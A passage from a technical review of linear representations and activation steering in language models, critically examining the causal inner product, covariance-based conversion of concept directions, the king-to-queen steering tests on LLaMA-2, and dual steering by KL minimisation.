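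If "roi" and "reine" each had a weight of 10%, the direction would again be (1, −4/3), although French words would still be rarer than English ones. So the weights must leave separable concepts uncorrelated, but they don't have to be equal. Using equal weights is a guess at how to make those concepts uncorrelated.

Weighting every vocabulary entry equally is not obviously a good guess. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that a uniform draw from a vocabulary produces mostly rare words, such as "rubato" and "scintillation". Many of LLaMA-2's 32,000 entries are not even whole words. The model splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", and each fragment counts as much as "the". Yokoi and colleagues compared equal weights with word-frequency weights on older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. On a benchmark of sentence similarity, the GloVe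 embeddings scored 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 after whitening with equal weights and 66.9 after whitening with frequency weights. The choice of weights can therefore change the result a great deal, but better similarity scores don't imply cleaner steering, and frequency weights would bring back the correlations that Park and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Checks and criticism of the estimate

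Park and colleagues check the assumption in an appendix. For each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 vocabulary entries, they plot the score on male⇒female against the score on English⇒French and find no correlation. The scores are correlated for two concepts that are not separable, the change from a verb's base form to its third-person form and the change from its base form to its "-ing" form.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the scores use embedding directions that already come from the rule. Their covariance is

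γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹Cov(γ)Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z,

which is the estimated causal inner product of the two concepts. The plot therefore repeats, for two pairs, the paper's main check that separable concepts come out nearly orthogonal. It is not independent evidence for the assumption.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes that main check. It applies the same whitening, in a version that Park and colleagues developed for categories such as "mammal", to categories that should show no such structure. One set consisted of emotions, including joy and sadness, and another of random lists of objects, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in the same category. Both gave nearly orthogonal directions, and so did a word-vector matrix with random, untrained entries. One reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal.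 Their cosines have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

The correlated verb concepts are not a strong contrast either. If two lists of word pairs share their base forms, as "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepting" do, both differences include the base form's vector, so their cosine would be ½ even if all word vectors were orthogonal and equally long.

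The reason an inner product is close to zero matters little for the conversion, though. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W to a context embedding changes the log-odds for concept Z in proportion to γ̄_ZᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, which is that inner product. If it is small because of high dimensionality, the side effect on Z is just as small as if the model had learned that W and Z are separable. The criticism undermines the claim that the inverse covariance reveals the causal structure of language, but it does not change the calculated effect of steering.

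High dimensionality cannot be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues also computed ordinary dot products between concepts in Google's Gemma-2B, where many separable concepts were far from orthogonal and became nearly orthogonal only under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, separable concepts were already fairly close to orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Whitening seems to matter less for categories in a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2B, the step from a category to a subcategory is close to orthogonal to the category's own vector, with or without whitening.

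*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also objects that if a transformation makes joy and sadness orthogonal, moving away from sadness no longer moves toward joy, so one can't steer both ways. This is a fair point about categories that each have their own vector, but it doesn't apply to a concept with counterfactual pairs, such as sad⇒happy. There, a single direction runs from one value to the other, and reversing its sign steers the other way.

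A finding in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the assumption. The paper compares people's ratings of words with the words' projections onto 28 semantic directions, and whitening lowered the agreement. The paper's explanation is that people's judgments draw on variation that the directions share, which whitening removes. If so, some concepts that can vary freely are still correlated across the vocabulary.

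With two concepts W and Z, the converted vector shifts Z by −Cov(s_W, s_Z)/Var(s_Z) for each unit it shifts W, where s_W and s_Z are a random word's scores on the two concepts. If words for kind things also tend to be words for beautiful things, steering toward "kind" would make "beautiful" less likely relative to "ugly", so the conversion would overcorrect for the correlation.

Some evidence also favors whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector down into a few learned features, on a model's word vectors. Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. Like the comparison with human ratings, this experiment tests how well whitened vectors describe words. It doesn't test what happens when one adds the converted vector to a context.

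The largest test of the covariance so far had a negative result. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) moved concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. They whitened the vectors of both languages, aligned them with a rotation and compared the result with the direction in the target language. Whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3% of the 68 cases. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, beat plain alignment in 51.0%. The difference between the real and fake covariances was not statistically significant (p = 0.95).

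This result is weaker evidence about the conversion rule than it may appear. Acharya and colleagues multiply the concept vectors by the inverse square root of the covariance, S⁻¹ in the notation above. That is the correct map for word vectors, but context embeddings need S. If the transported vectors are differences between activations, as the paper's extraction method implies, the test uses the wrong map. Acharya and colleagues also compute the matrix differently, using only one language's words and not subtracting the mean word vector. Adding the same vector to every word vector therefore changes their matrix, although it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

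Another result from Acharya and colleagues fits the rule better. The inverse covariance divides each component of a vector by the variance of the word vectors in that direction, so an embedding direction should lie more in the low-variance directions of the vocabulary than the unembedding direction does. They found that differences between word vectors leaned toward high-variance directions in the four models they checked, while differences between last-layer activations leaned toward low-variance ones in all 17. This match is only suggestive, because they computed the activations from single words in isolation. The activation after "king" predicts the word that follows "king", so the difference between the activations after "king" and "queen" does not measure λ̄_W for the next word.

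Their results also suggest a numerical problem. The ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of their matrices ranged from about 2,600 to 284,000. Leaving in the mean probably inflates these figures, but if the ratio for Cov(γ) is anywhere near them, the inverse magnifies an error in a low-variance direction thousands of times more than one in a high-variance direction. Such errors are likely because Park and colleagues estimate γ̄_W by averaging over counterfactual pairs, and they had 11 pairs for male⇒female.

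A common remedy, which Acharya and colleagues use, is to add εI, a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, before inverting. The converted vector becomes (Cov(γ) + εI)⁻¹γ̄_W. This vector depends on the choice of coordinates again, because the identity matrix, unlike the covariance, does not change with them. As ε grows, the vector's direction approaches that of γ̄_W, so steering with a heavily regularised vector is close to adding γ̄_W unconverted.

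## Does the converted direction steer a real language model?

The evidence so far indicates that the converted direction does steer a real language model, at least for the next word. Park and colleagues tested the rule λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W on LLaMA-2, in work first posted in November 2023 and published at ICML in 2024. Their results are harder to interpret than they look, because one of the experiments doesn't use the conversion and anyone can calculate the outcome of the main steering test without giving the model any text.

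### Word pairs for 27 concepts

Park and colleagues collected 641 counterfactual pairs for 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, comparatives, capital letters, countries and their capitals, and translation between English, French, German and Spanish. According to their appendix, 18 concepts (22 according to the main text) come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a published collection of word pairs for testing analogies. ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for eight more, and the country capitals come from a public list. The number of pairs per concept ranges from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive to 63 for noun⇒plural.

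They estimated γ̄_W by averaging the differences between the vectors of the two words in each pair, then scaled it to length 1 under the causal inner product. They dropped any word that LLaMA-2 splits into pieces, but they could not avoid words that are also pieces of other words, which they say adds a lot of noise. For instance, the French word "est" is also the first piece of "estuary" and "estrogen", so the same vector is used for all three.

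To test whether the pairs of a concept share a direction, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the direction from the rest, and took its causal inner product with the difference of the left-out pair. For comparison, they also took its causal inner product with the differences of 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs scored clearly higher than the random ones in 26 of the 27 concepts. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

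This test also predicts the effect of steering, although Park and colleagues don't present it that way. The causal inner product of γ̄_W with γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) equals λ̄_Wᵀ(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), which is how much the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ rise when one adds λ̄_W to the context embedding. So for nearly every concept, a steering vector built without a given pair would still shift that pair's log-odds in the right direction. This is the paper's broadest evidence for the conversion.

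The test is weaker evidence that the steps from word to word are parallel. The concept thing⇒color passed, with pairs such as "ant" and "black". All the first words are things and all the second words are colors, so the average difference runs from one group to the other. Pairing "ant" with "green" and "grass" with "black" would hardly change the average score, so the test would also pass for two groups of words with no meaningful pairing between them.

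### The unconverted direction as a probe

Park and colleagues tested the measurement theorem on French⇒Spanish. They collected 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia, each stopping just before a word with a known translation, such as "musique" or "música". The theorem predicts that γ̄_Wᵀλ is negative for the French contexts and positive for the Spanish ones, and their histograms match this prediction. The male⇒female direction, which they used as a control, did not separate the two languages. In an appendix, they repeated the test with all 27 directions, and again with English and French contexts.

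Park and colleagues give only histograms, with no accuracy figure and no comparison with a trained probe. The experiment also does not test the conversion, because a probe should use γ̄_W without converting it.

### Steering from "king" to "queen"

To test the converted direction, Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for sentence openings that "king" should complete and kept the 15 after which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. Examples are "Long live the" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". To the context embedding of each one they added

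α Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_C, with α from 0 to 0.4,

where C was male⇒female, lower⇒upper or French⇒Spanish. They then recorded the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king".

Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" and left those of "King" nearly unchanged. Adding the lower⇒upper vector raised the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" nearly unchanged, and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either. These results are what the intervention theorem predicts.

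The 15 contexts provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would, because adding a given vector shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount in every context. Only the starting log-odds differ. With three directions and two pairs of words, the test measures six shifts, which one can compute from the word vectors alone. The male⇒female direction here is the average over all 11 pairs. If "king" and "queen" are among them, Park and colleagues tested the direction on a pair that helped to define it.

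Rankings of the most likely words do depend on the context, because they also depend on how likely each word was before steering. These are the top five words for two of the contexts, in order:

| α | "Long live the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | king, King, Queen, queen, (underscore) | king, monarch, member, her, person |
| 0.1 | Queen, queen, king, King, (underscore) | king, monarch, her, member, person |
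| 0.2 | queen, Queen, (underscore), lady, king | her, monarch, member, woman, queen |
| 0.3 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women | woman, queen, monarch, her, member |
| 0.4 | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women | woman, queen, female, her, member |

Steering works in both contexts. After "Long live the", "Queen" or "queen" ranks first from α = 0.1, and "king" is off the list by α = 0.3. In the other context, "woman" reaches first place but "queen" never does.

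The rankings also show some side effects. Capitalisation is separable from sex, so steering should not change the log-odds of "Queen" against "queen". Yet "Queen" ranks above "queen" at α = 0.1 and below it at 0.2. The shift may be small. Park and colleagues did not plot this pair and tracked "King" against "king" instead. In the monarchy context, "monarch" ranks above "member" up to α = 0.3 and below it at 0.4, although neither word specifies a sex.

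Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the female direction, but here it is probably the first piece of "hereditary". It was already in fourth place before any steering, and "the ruler is usually a her" is an unlikely sentence. If so, steering raised it because it shares a vector with the pronoun, and the model's most likely continuation at α = 0.2 had become a word unrelated to women. Similarly, after "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top entry at α = 0.2 is "em", which could begin either "emperor" or "empress".

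### How far the rest of the vocabulary moves

Park and colleagues don't measure side effects over the whole vocabulary, but their formula implies an average. Adding αλ̄_W changes the logit of a word y by αλ̄_Wᵀγ(y). For a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the variance of this change is

α²λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_W = α²γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W = α²,

because they scaled γ̄_W to make the last product 1. At α = 0.4, then, logits move with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the log-odds between two random words with a standard deviation of about 0.57. A typical pair of words sees its odds multiplied or divided by about 1.8. Some of that is intended, as when "actress" gains on "actor", but most pairs of words have nothing to do with sex.

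Any other vector with the same effect on the concept would do worse by this measure. For every displacement v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(vᵀγ̄_W)² ≤ (vᵀCov(γ)v)(γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W),

with equality only when v is a multiple of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. The left side is the squared effect on the concept, and vᵀCov(γ)v is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary. So of all the vectors that raise the concept by a given amount, the converted one disturbs the vocabulary least. In the four-word example, plain addition and the converted vector both raised "queen" against "king" by 1, but the logits changed with a standard deviation of 0.64 under plain addition and 0.5 under the conversion.

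This argument for the conversion is more robust than the original derivation because it doesn't require thousands of separable concepts. Its weakness is that it counts all 32,000 vocabulary entries equally, although only a handful are plausible next words after any given text. A vector can change the average word's score very little and still reorder those few.

### The missing comparison with plain addition

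None of the steering runs adds γ̄_W without converting it, so they don't test whether the conversion improves on plain addition. The closest substitute is the paper's comparison of inner products, because the inner product of two concepts' directions also predicts how far steering one concept will shift the other. The causal inner product predicts the shift from adding the converted vector, and the ordinary dot product predicts the shift from adding the unconverted one.

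Most of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, apart from related groups such as the verb forms and the language pairs. Capitalisation was also linked to every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalises all nouns.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports that the ordinary dot product also does surprisingly well in LLaMA-2. It suggests that the initial weights or some side effect of training may favour word vectors that spread about equally in all directions, which would make Cov(γ) close to a multiple of the identity. The two products differed most clearly on frequent⇒infrequent, the step from a common word to a rarer synonym, such as "bad" to "terrible". Its ordinary dot product with many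 separable concepts was high, but its causal inner product with them was much lower. Adding an unconverted direction in LLaMA-2 would therefore often change how rare the model's words are, and the conversion should mostly prevent this.

They also tried an inner product with a matrix AᵀA, where every entry of A was the absolute value of a random number, and found no semantic structure in it. This is a poor control because a matrix of positive entries gives enormous weight to the sum of a vector's entries, which makes unrelated concepts look similar for a reason unrelated to language.

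Park and colleagues offer a possible reason for the ordinary dot product's failure in Gemma-2B. The model uses the same vectors to read input words and to score output words, so the position of the origin carries meaning. Plain addition should do worst in such a model, but they report only the inner products for Gemma-2B. They steered only LLaMA-2, where plain addition and the converted direction probably differ least. *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a later paper by Park and colleagues, does show plain addition leaking probability to unrelated words in Gemma-3-4B, but it proposes a different remedy, dual steering.

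Every test also measures only the effect on the next word. Steering a whole sentence would require adding the vector again at each position, including positions where the next word is "of" or a comma and has no sex to change. Each altered word would also become part of the context for later words, and the theorem does not cover how such changes accumulate.

### Steering toward a category

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to categories without counterfactual pairs, such as "animal", using Gemma-2B. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and kept 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in Gemma's vocabulary.

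Working in whitened coordinates, they looked for a direction for each category along which its words score high and nearly alike. They note that the result is similar to the average of the category's whitened word vectors. In the original coordinates, adding that average to the context embedding means adding

Cov(γ)⁻¹(E[γ | animal] − E[γ]),

which is the conversion rule applied to the difference between the average animal word and the average word.

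Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70% of the words in a category. A word's score is the amount by which steering with that vector raises its logit, so a vector for "animal" should raise the logits of animal words that weren't used to build it. The held-out 30% scored about the same as the fitted words, while random words scored near zero. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words scored near zero too. The results were largely the same in LLaMA-3-8B.

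For three contrasts in Gemma-2B, they also calculated the change in log-odds directly. Each row of the table gives the mean and standard deviation of this change over all pairs of words, for the steered contrast and for a narrower contrast within one of its categories, which steering should not change.

| Vector added | Change on its own pairs | Narrower contrast | Change there |
|---|---|---|---|
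| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The intended changes are large. A shift of 5.13 multiplies the probability of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The unintended changes average close to zero, and the paper concludes that the off-target concept changes very little.

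The standard deviations are evidence against that conclusion. With a spread of 1.22, the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile typically go up or down by a factor of about 3.4, whereas the theory requires no change for any pair. If the vectors have length 1 in whitened coordinates, as "normalized" suggests, the log-odds between two words picked at random from the vocabulary would have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, which is only slightly larger than the spread for mammals and reptiles. This is consistent with the criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that near-orthogonality appears even among categories without real structure.

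The calculation also somewhat favours the method, because the vectors in the table were fitted to all of each category's words, including those in the scored pairs. As the paper points out, the changes do not depend on the context, so this calculation too is arithmetic on word vectors and does not test what Gemma writes.

An appendix repeats the geometric analysis without whitening, and the step from a category to its subcategory is then no longer orthogonal to the category's vector. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found the two close to orthogonal with or without whitening in the same model, so whether whitening helps with hierarchies is disputed. Both analyses compare angles, and neither shows which vector steers better.

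Two papers build on the same inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how separable concepts are across languages, treating values near zero as a sign of separability. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the whitened space and defines a concept's direction partly by requiring that adding it leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged, which is more than the intervention theorem guarantees.

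## Why can steering still disturb unrelated words, and does a context-dependent conversion fix it?

The tests with "king" and "queen" measured the log-odds between chosen words. Three of the people who designed those tests later criticised this measure in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park et al., ICML 2026), objecting that "logit differences are not probabilities." A vector can leave the log-odds of "King" against "king" unchanged and still make both words much less likely, because the probabilities of all words must add up to 1. The same shift in log-odds can also change a word's probability by very different amounts. If "queen" and "king" are the only possible words, raising the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 takes "queen" from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

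The objection matters most for words such as "friend", which the intervention theorem does not cover.

### A vocabulary with one neutral word

Suppose a model has three words, with γ(father) = (0, 0), γ(mother) = (1, 0) and γ(friend) = (0, 1). It is completing "He is my", an example from Park and colleagues, and the context embedding λ₀ = (0, 0) makes all three words equally likely. The probe is the step from "father" to "mother", β = (1, 0), where β is the 2026 paper's symbol for a probe's weights. Ideally, steering toward "female" would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" at one third.

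We steer until "mother" is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as "father", so the first entry of λ must be 2. The methods differ only in the second entry, which is the logit of "friend".

Plain addition moves λ to (2, 0). The logit of "friend" stays at 0, and so do its log-odds against "father". But its probability falls from 33.3% to 10.7%, because the higher logit of "mother" increases the total that the softmax divides by.

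Converting the probe with the vocabulary covariance does better. For these three words, Cov(γ) has the rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 2/9), and its inverse has the rows (6, 3) and (3, 6). The converted probe is (6, 3), so λ moves to (2, 1). This raises the logit of "friend" by 1, which partly offsets the larger softmax total. "Friend" ends at 24.5%, so it still loses about a quarter of its probability to an unrelated change.

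### Adding the probe to the expected word vector

Park and colleagues propose a different way to use the probe. They work with the expected unembedding vector,

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y),

which is the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them in this context. In the three-word example φ is simply (P(mother), P(friend)). Since φ is an average of word vectors, it belongs to the same space as a probe, and one can add the two without a type mismatch. Dual steering does exactly this. It looks for the context embedding λ that satisfies

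φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ,

where t > 0 sets the strength. A change of coordinates turns φ into Aφ + b and β into Aβ, so the equation picks out the same output probabilities in all coordinates.

The rule follows from asking for the smallest change to the model's output that reaches a given probe score. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

It is zero when P, the output distribution before steering, equals Q, the distribution after steering. It is large when a word that is likely under P is very unlikely under Q.

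1. Let A(λ) = log Σ exp(λᵀγ(y)), the logarithm of the softmax's total. Then log P(y | λ) = λᵀγ(y) − A(λ), and substituting this into the definition gives D(P_λ₀‖P_λ) = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)ᵀ(λ − λ₀).
2. The gradient of A is φ(λ), so the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀).
3. The context embeddings with a probe score of c form the flat surface βᵀλ = c, and β is perpendicular to it. Where the divergence is smallest on this surface, its gradient must be perpendicular to the surface too. It is therefore a multiple of β, and φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) = tβ.

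The KL divergence is convex in λ, so a point that meets this condition is a minimum. By the same argument, minimizing the ordinary squared distance between λ and λ₀ instead gives plain addition.

In the three-word example, adding t(1, 0) to φ raises P(mother) by t and leaves P(friend) unchanged. With t = 0.254, "mother" rises to 58.7% and "father" drops to 7.9%, so the ratio of "mother" to "father" is e². The context embedding that produces these probabilities is (2, 1.43).

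| | Before steering | Plain addition | Vocabulary covariance | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1.43) |
| father | 33.3% | 10.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| mother | 33.3% | 78.7% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| friend | 33.3% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.474 | 0.309 | 0.289 |

### How the two conversions are related

For a small displacement Δλ, the divergence is approximately

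½ Δλᵀ Cov(γ | λ₀) Δλ,

where Cov(γ | λ₀) is the covariance of the word vectors when each word counts in proportion to its current probability. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, arrive at the same expression and point out what it measures. The change in a word's logit is Δλᵀγ(y), so the cost of a steering vector is half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own predictions. A shift that all words share costs nothing, since the softmax cancels it.

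Every vocabulary entry had equal weight in the earlier argument for Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. If we weight words by their probability at λ₀, the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that moving along Cov(γ | λ₀)⁻¹β gives the smallest variance in logit changes for a given increase in probe score. Dual steering starts in this direction.

At λ = 0 every logit is zero and every word is equally likely, so Cov(γ | 0) is the vocabulary covariance. Cov(γ)⁻¹β is therefore the first step that dual steering takes from λ = 0. The fixed conversion uses this direction in every context and at every steering strength, as if all next words were always equally likely.

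In the three-word example, the fixed conversion and dual steering start in the same direction and then diverge. The direction of the dual step at any point is (1, s), where s is the share of "mother" in the combined probability of "mother" and "father". At the start s is ½, which matches the converted vector (6, 3). As s grows, each further rise in the logit of "mother" increases the softmax denominator more, so the logit of "friend" has to rise faster to keep its probability constant. The dual path therefore bends, while the fixed conversion continues in a straight line. Steering until "mother" is e⁴ times as likely as "father" leaves "friend" with a probability of 11.7% under the fixed conversion and one third under dual steering.

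In the earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", they never separate. There λᵀγ is the sum of a part for sex and a part for language, so the model chooses the two independently in every context. If p is the probability of a female word and q that of a French one,

Cov(γ | λ) = G diag(p(1 − p), q(1 − q)) Gᵀ,

where the columns of G are again the steps (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Converting (1, 0) with this matrix gives (1, −4/3) divided by p(1 − p). Only the length depends on the context. In the context (−1, 0), for instance, where 26.9% of the probability is on female words, the factor is 5.1 instead of the 4 that equal weights gave. Both methods therefore move λ along the same line. That vocabulary has a word for every combination of sex and language and none without a sex, which is the case for which the causal inner product was designed. Real vocabularies are full of words like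 "friend".

### What the off-target theorem assumes

The derivation so far limits the total change in the output, including the change one wants. To turn this into a statement about side effects, Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs for the concept W and neutral words. They call a distribution concept-factorizable if one can write it as

P(y) = P^W(w) P^Z(z) for the word with value w in pair z, and P(y) = P^Z(y) for a neutral word.

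Here P^W describes how each pair divides its probability between its two words. The off-target distribution P^Z gives the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word. In the "He is my" example, "father" and "mother" together form one item of P^Z, which one might call "parent", and "friend" is another.

If the distributions before and after steering both have this form, the divergence splits into two parts:

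D(P_λ₀‖P_λ) = m₀ · D(P^W_λ₀‖P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ₀‖P^Z_λ).

The number m₀ is the total probability of all pairs before steering. If the probe is accurate, every context with the same probe score has the same P^W, so the first part of the divergence is the same at every point on the surface βᵀλ = c. The point that minimises the whole divergence therefore also minimises the second part, which is the off-target change. In the three-word example, the first part is ⅔ × 0.434 = 0.289 for every method. The rest of each divergence in the table is off-target change, which is 0.185 for plain addition, 0.020 for the vocabulary covariance and zero for dual steering.

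The assumption is strong because every pair must divide its probability in the same ratio, so "aunt" must be exactly as likely relative to "uncle" as "mother" is relative to "father". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *FishBack* that a similar condition in their own theorem holds exactly when all pairs have the same log-odds. The theorem needs this at the starting point and on the whole surface, and those contexts together span the space, so the steps from "father" to "mother" and from "uncle" to "aunt" would have to be identical vectors. In a real model, these steps are only roughly equal. Park and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail in practice. Even then, dual steering still makes the smallest total change for a given probe score, because the derivation of φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ does not use the assumption.

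Even the smallest possible disturbance to unrelated words need not be zero. Two dimensions are enough to give three words any probabilities, which is why "friend" could stay at exactly one third. But Gemma-3-4B has more than a hundred times as many vocabulary entries as dimensions, so most target distributions have no context embedding that produces them. This generally includes the ideal distribution, in which only the split within pairs changes.

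### When the probability sits on a few words

There is no simple formula for the λ that has a given φ, so one has to follow the path in small steps. Since a small displacement changes φ by about Cov(γ | λ)Δλ, each step solves

Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εβ

for a small ε, moves λ, and computes the covariance again at the new point.

The equation may have no solution, because φ is an average of word vectors and cannot leave the region they enclose. In the three-word example this region is a triangle, and t can never reach ⅓, where all of the probability of "father" would have moved to "mother". In a language model the problem often appears at the first step, because the model is usually fairly sure of the next word. Suppose all the probability is on "father" and "uncle". The word vectors that have any probability then vary only along the direction from "father" to "uncle", so the covariance matrix has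 rank one and no displacement moves φ toward "mother".

Park and colleagues deal with this by regularization. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix and solve

(Cov(γ | λ) + αI)v = β,

then move λ by a fixed distance in the direction of v, and repeat. This is a regularized form of Newton's method. They set α = 0.005 for both of the models they tested.

To see what α does, suppose the likely words do not differ along β at all, so that Cov(γ | λ)β = 0. The solution is then v = β/α, which points in the direction of β. So where the covariance contains no information about the concept, the algorithm uses plain addition, the method it is meant to replace. It keeps adding β until words like "mother" are probable enough to affect the covariance, and then it follows the dual direction. Park and colleagues describe the early phase as a nudge toward higher-entropy (more spread-out) distributions.

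They measured the cosine between β and the change in φ at each step, and the results agree with this account. Under dual steering, the cosine starts below 1, rises over the first steps, and falls again once the path gets close to the edge of the region that φ cannot leave. Under plain addition, it stays lower throughout. Plain addition tends to move φ through the middle of the region, where many irrelevant words have a noticeable probability, while dual steering moves φ along the edges.

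This method takes far more computation than steering with a fixed vector. Building and inverting the covariance matrix for Gemma's full vocabulary of 262,000 entries at every step would be impractical. Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most likely words, which changes the matrix very little, and solve the equation with about 20 rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors. Anyone steering a whole text would have to repeat this at every word, because there is no single vector to store and reuse.

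### The experiments on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with plain addition on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. The theory fits MetaCLIP-2 because a softmax over a fixed set of images can give the probability of each image for a given caption. The caption's embedding then corresponds to λ, and the images' embeddings correspond to the word vectors.

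For Gemma, they collected verbs that the model produces after openings such as "I don't want to" and had Claude match them with their other forms and French translations. This gave over 300 pairs for concepts such as verb⇒third-person, verb⇒past and English⇒French. They then computed context embeddings for 10,000 passages of web text. For each concept, they kept the contexts in which the three most likely next words were all on one side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. For MetaCLIP-2, they used images from the COCO photo collection and a generated set of coloured shapes, for concepts such as dog⇒cat and blue⇒red. For dog⇒cat, a photo of a dog beside a bicycle pairs with one of a cat beside a bicycle, and a photo with both animals counts as neutral.

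One probe, Δμ, is the difference between the two groups' mean context embeddings. The other, which this section calls Δφ, is the same difference computed from φ(λ) instead of λ. Both separated the two groups in held-out contexts. Neither is the unembedding direction, which is the recommended probe under the measurement theorem, although the word pairs needed to estimate it were available.

Steering continued until the target words had 99.99% of the probability of all pairs. The paper records three kinds of side effect during steering and compares the methods at equal target probability.

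- The total probability of the counterfactual pairs should stay constant, since an ideal intervention only moves probability within pairs.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering should stay near zero. This is the quantity that dual steering minimises by design.
- The ranking of the off-target items should not change. For each item, the paper takes the difference between 1/rank before and 1/rank after, and weights it by the item's starting probability. An item that slips from first to second place contributes half its probability, and one that slips from tenth to eleventh contributes almost nothing.

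Dual steering and plain addition both reached the target. Dual steering along Δφ was better on all three measures for English⇒French in Gemma, yellow⇒green among the shapes and carrot⇒broccoli among the photographs. With the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and the concept verb⇒third-person, dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain addition shifted a lot of probability to "to" along the way. With the caption "a photo of one cat" and the concept cat⇒dog, plain addition ranked a picture of a cat and a dog together first partway through.

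The paper's results on mixing two contexts suggest why that picture came up. Halfway between two context embeddings λ₀ and λ₁, the probability of each output is proportional to √(P₀(y)P₁(y)), so an output must be plausible in both contexts to be likely. Halfway between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog", a black-and-white dog becomes much more likely than under either caption. Halfway between φ(λ₀) and φ(λ₁), the output is close to an average of the two distributions, so black dogs and white dogs both remain likely. Moving λ in a straight line from cats toward dogs similarly favours outputs that fit both.

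The paper presents these comparisons as curves without summary numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is. It also compares dual steering only with plain addition, not with the fixed vector Cov(γ)⁻¹β. The three-word example suggests that the fixed conversion would have given much of the same advantage over plain addition at moderate strength, but we don't know whether it does so in Gemma.

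### Mean differences and the reverse divergence

Plain addition did well in some tests, most often with Δμ. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the pairs steady and the off-target divergence low. This fits the distinction between the two spaces, since Δμ belongs with λ and Δφ with φ. The paper's main comparison uses Δφ. Plain addition of Δμ still shifted the rankings of off-target items, so Park and colleagues prefer dual steering for both directions.

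They also ask whether a mirror image of their theorem would justify adding Δμ to λ. Suppose a vector δ from the space of context embeddings predicts the concept from φ, so that P(W = 1) = σ(δᵀφ(λ) + b). Among all λ that reach a given value of δᵀφ(λ), the one that minimizes the reversed KL divergence, D(P_λ‖P_λ₀), is λ = λ₀ + tδ, which is plain addition.

The part about side effects doesn't carry over. With the arguments reversed, the divergence splits into

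m_λ · D(P^W_λ‖P^W_λ₀) + D(P^Z_λ‖P^Z_λ₀),

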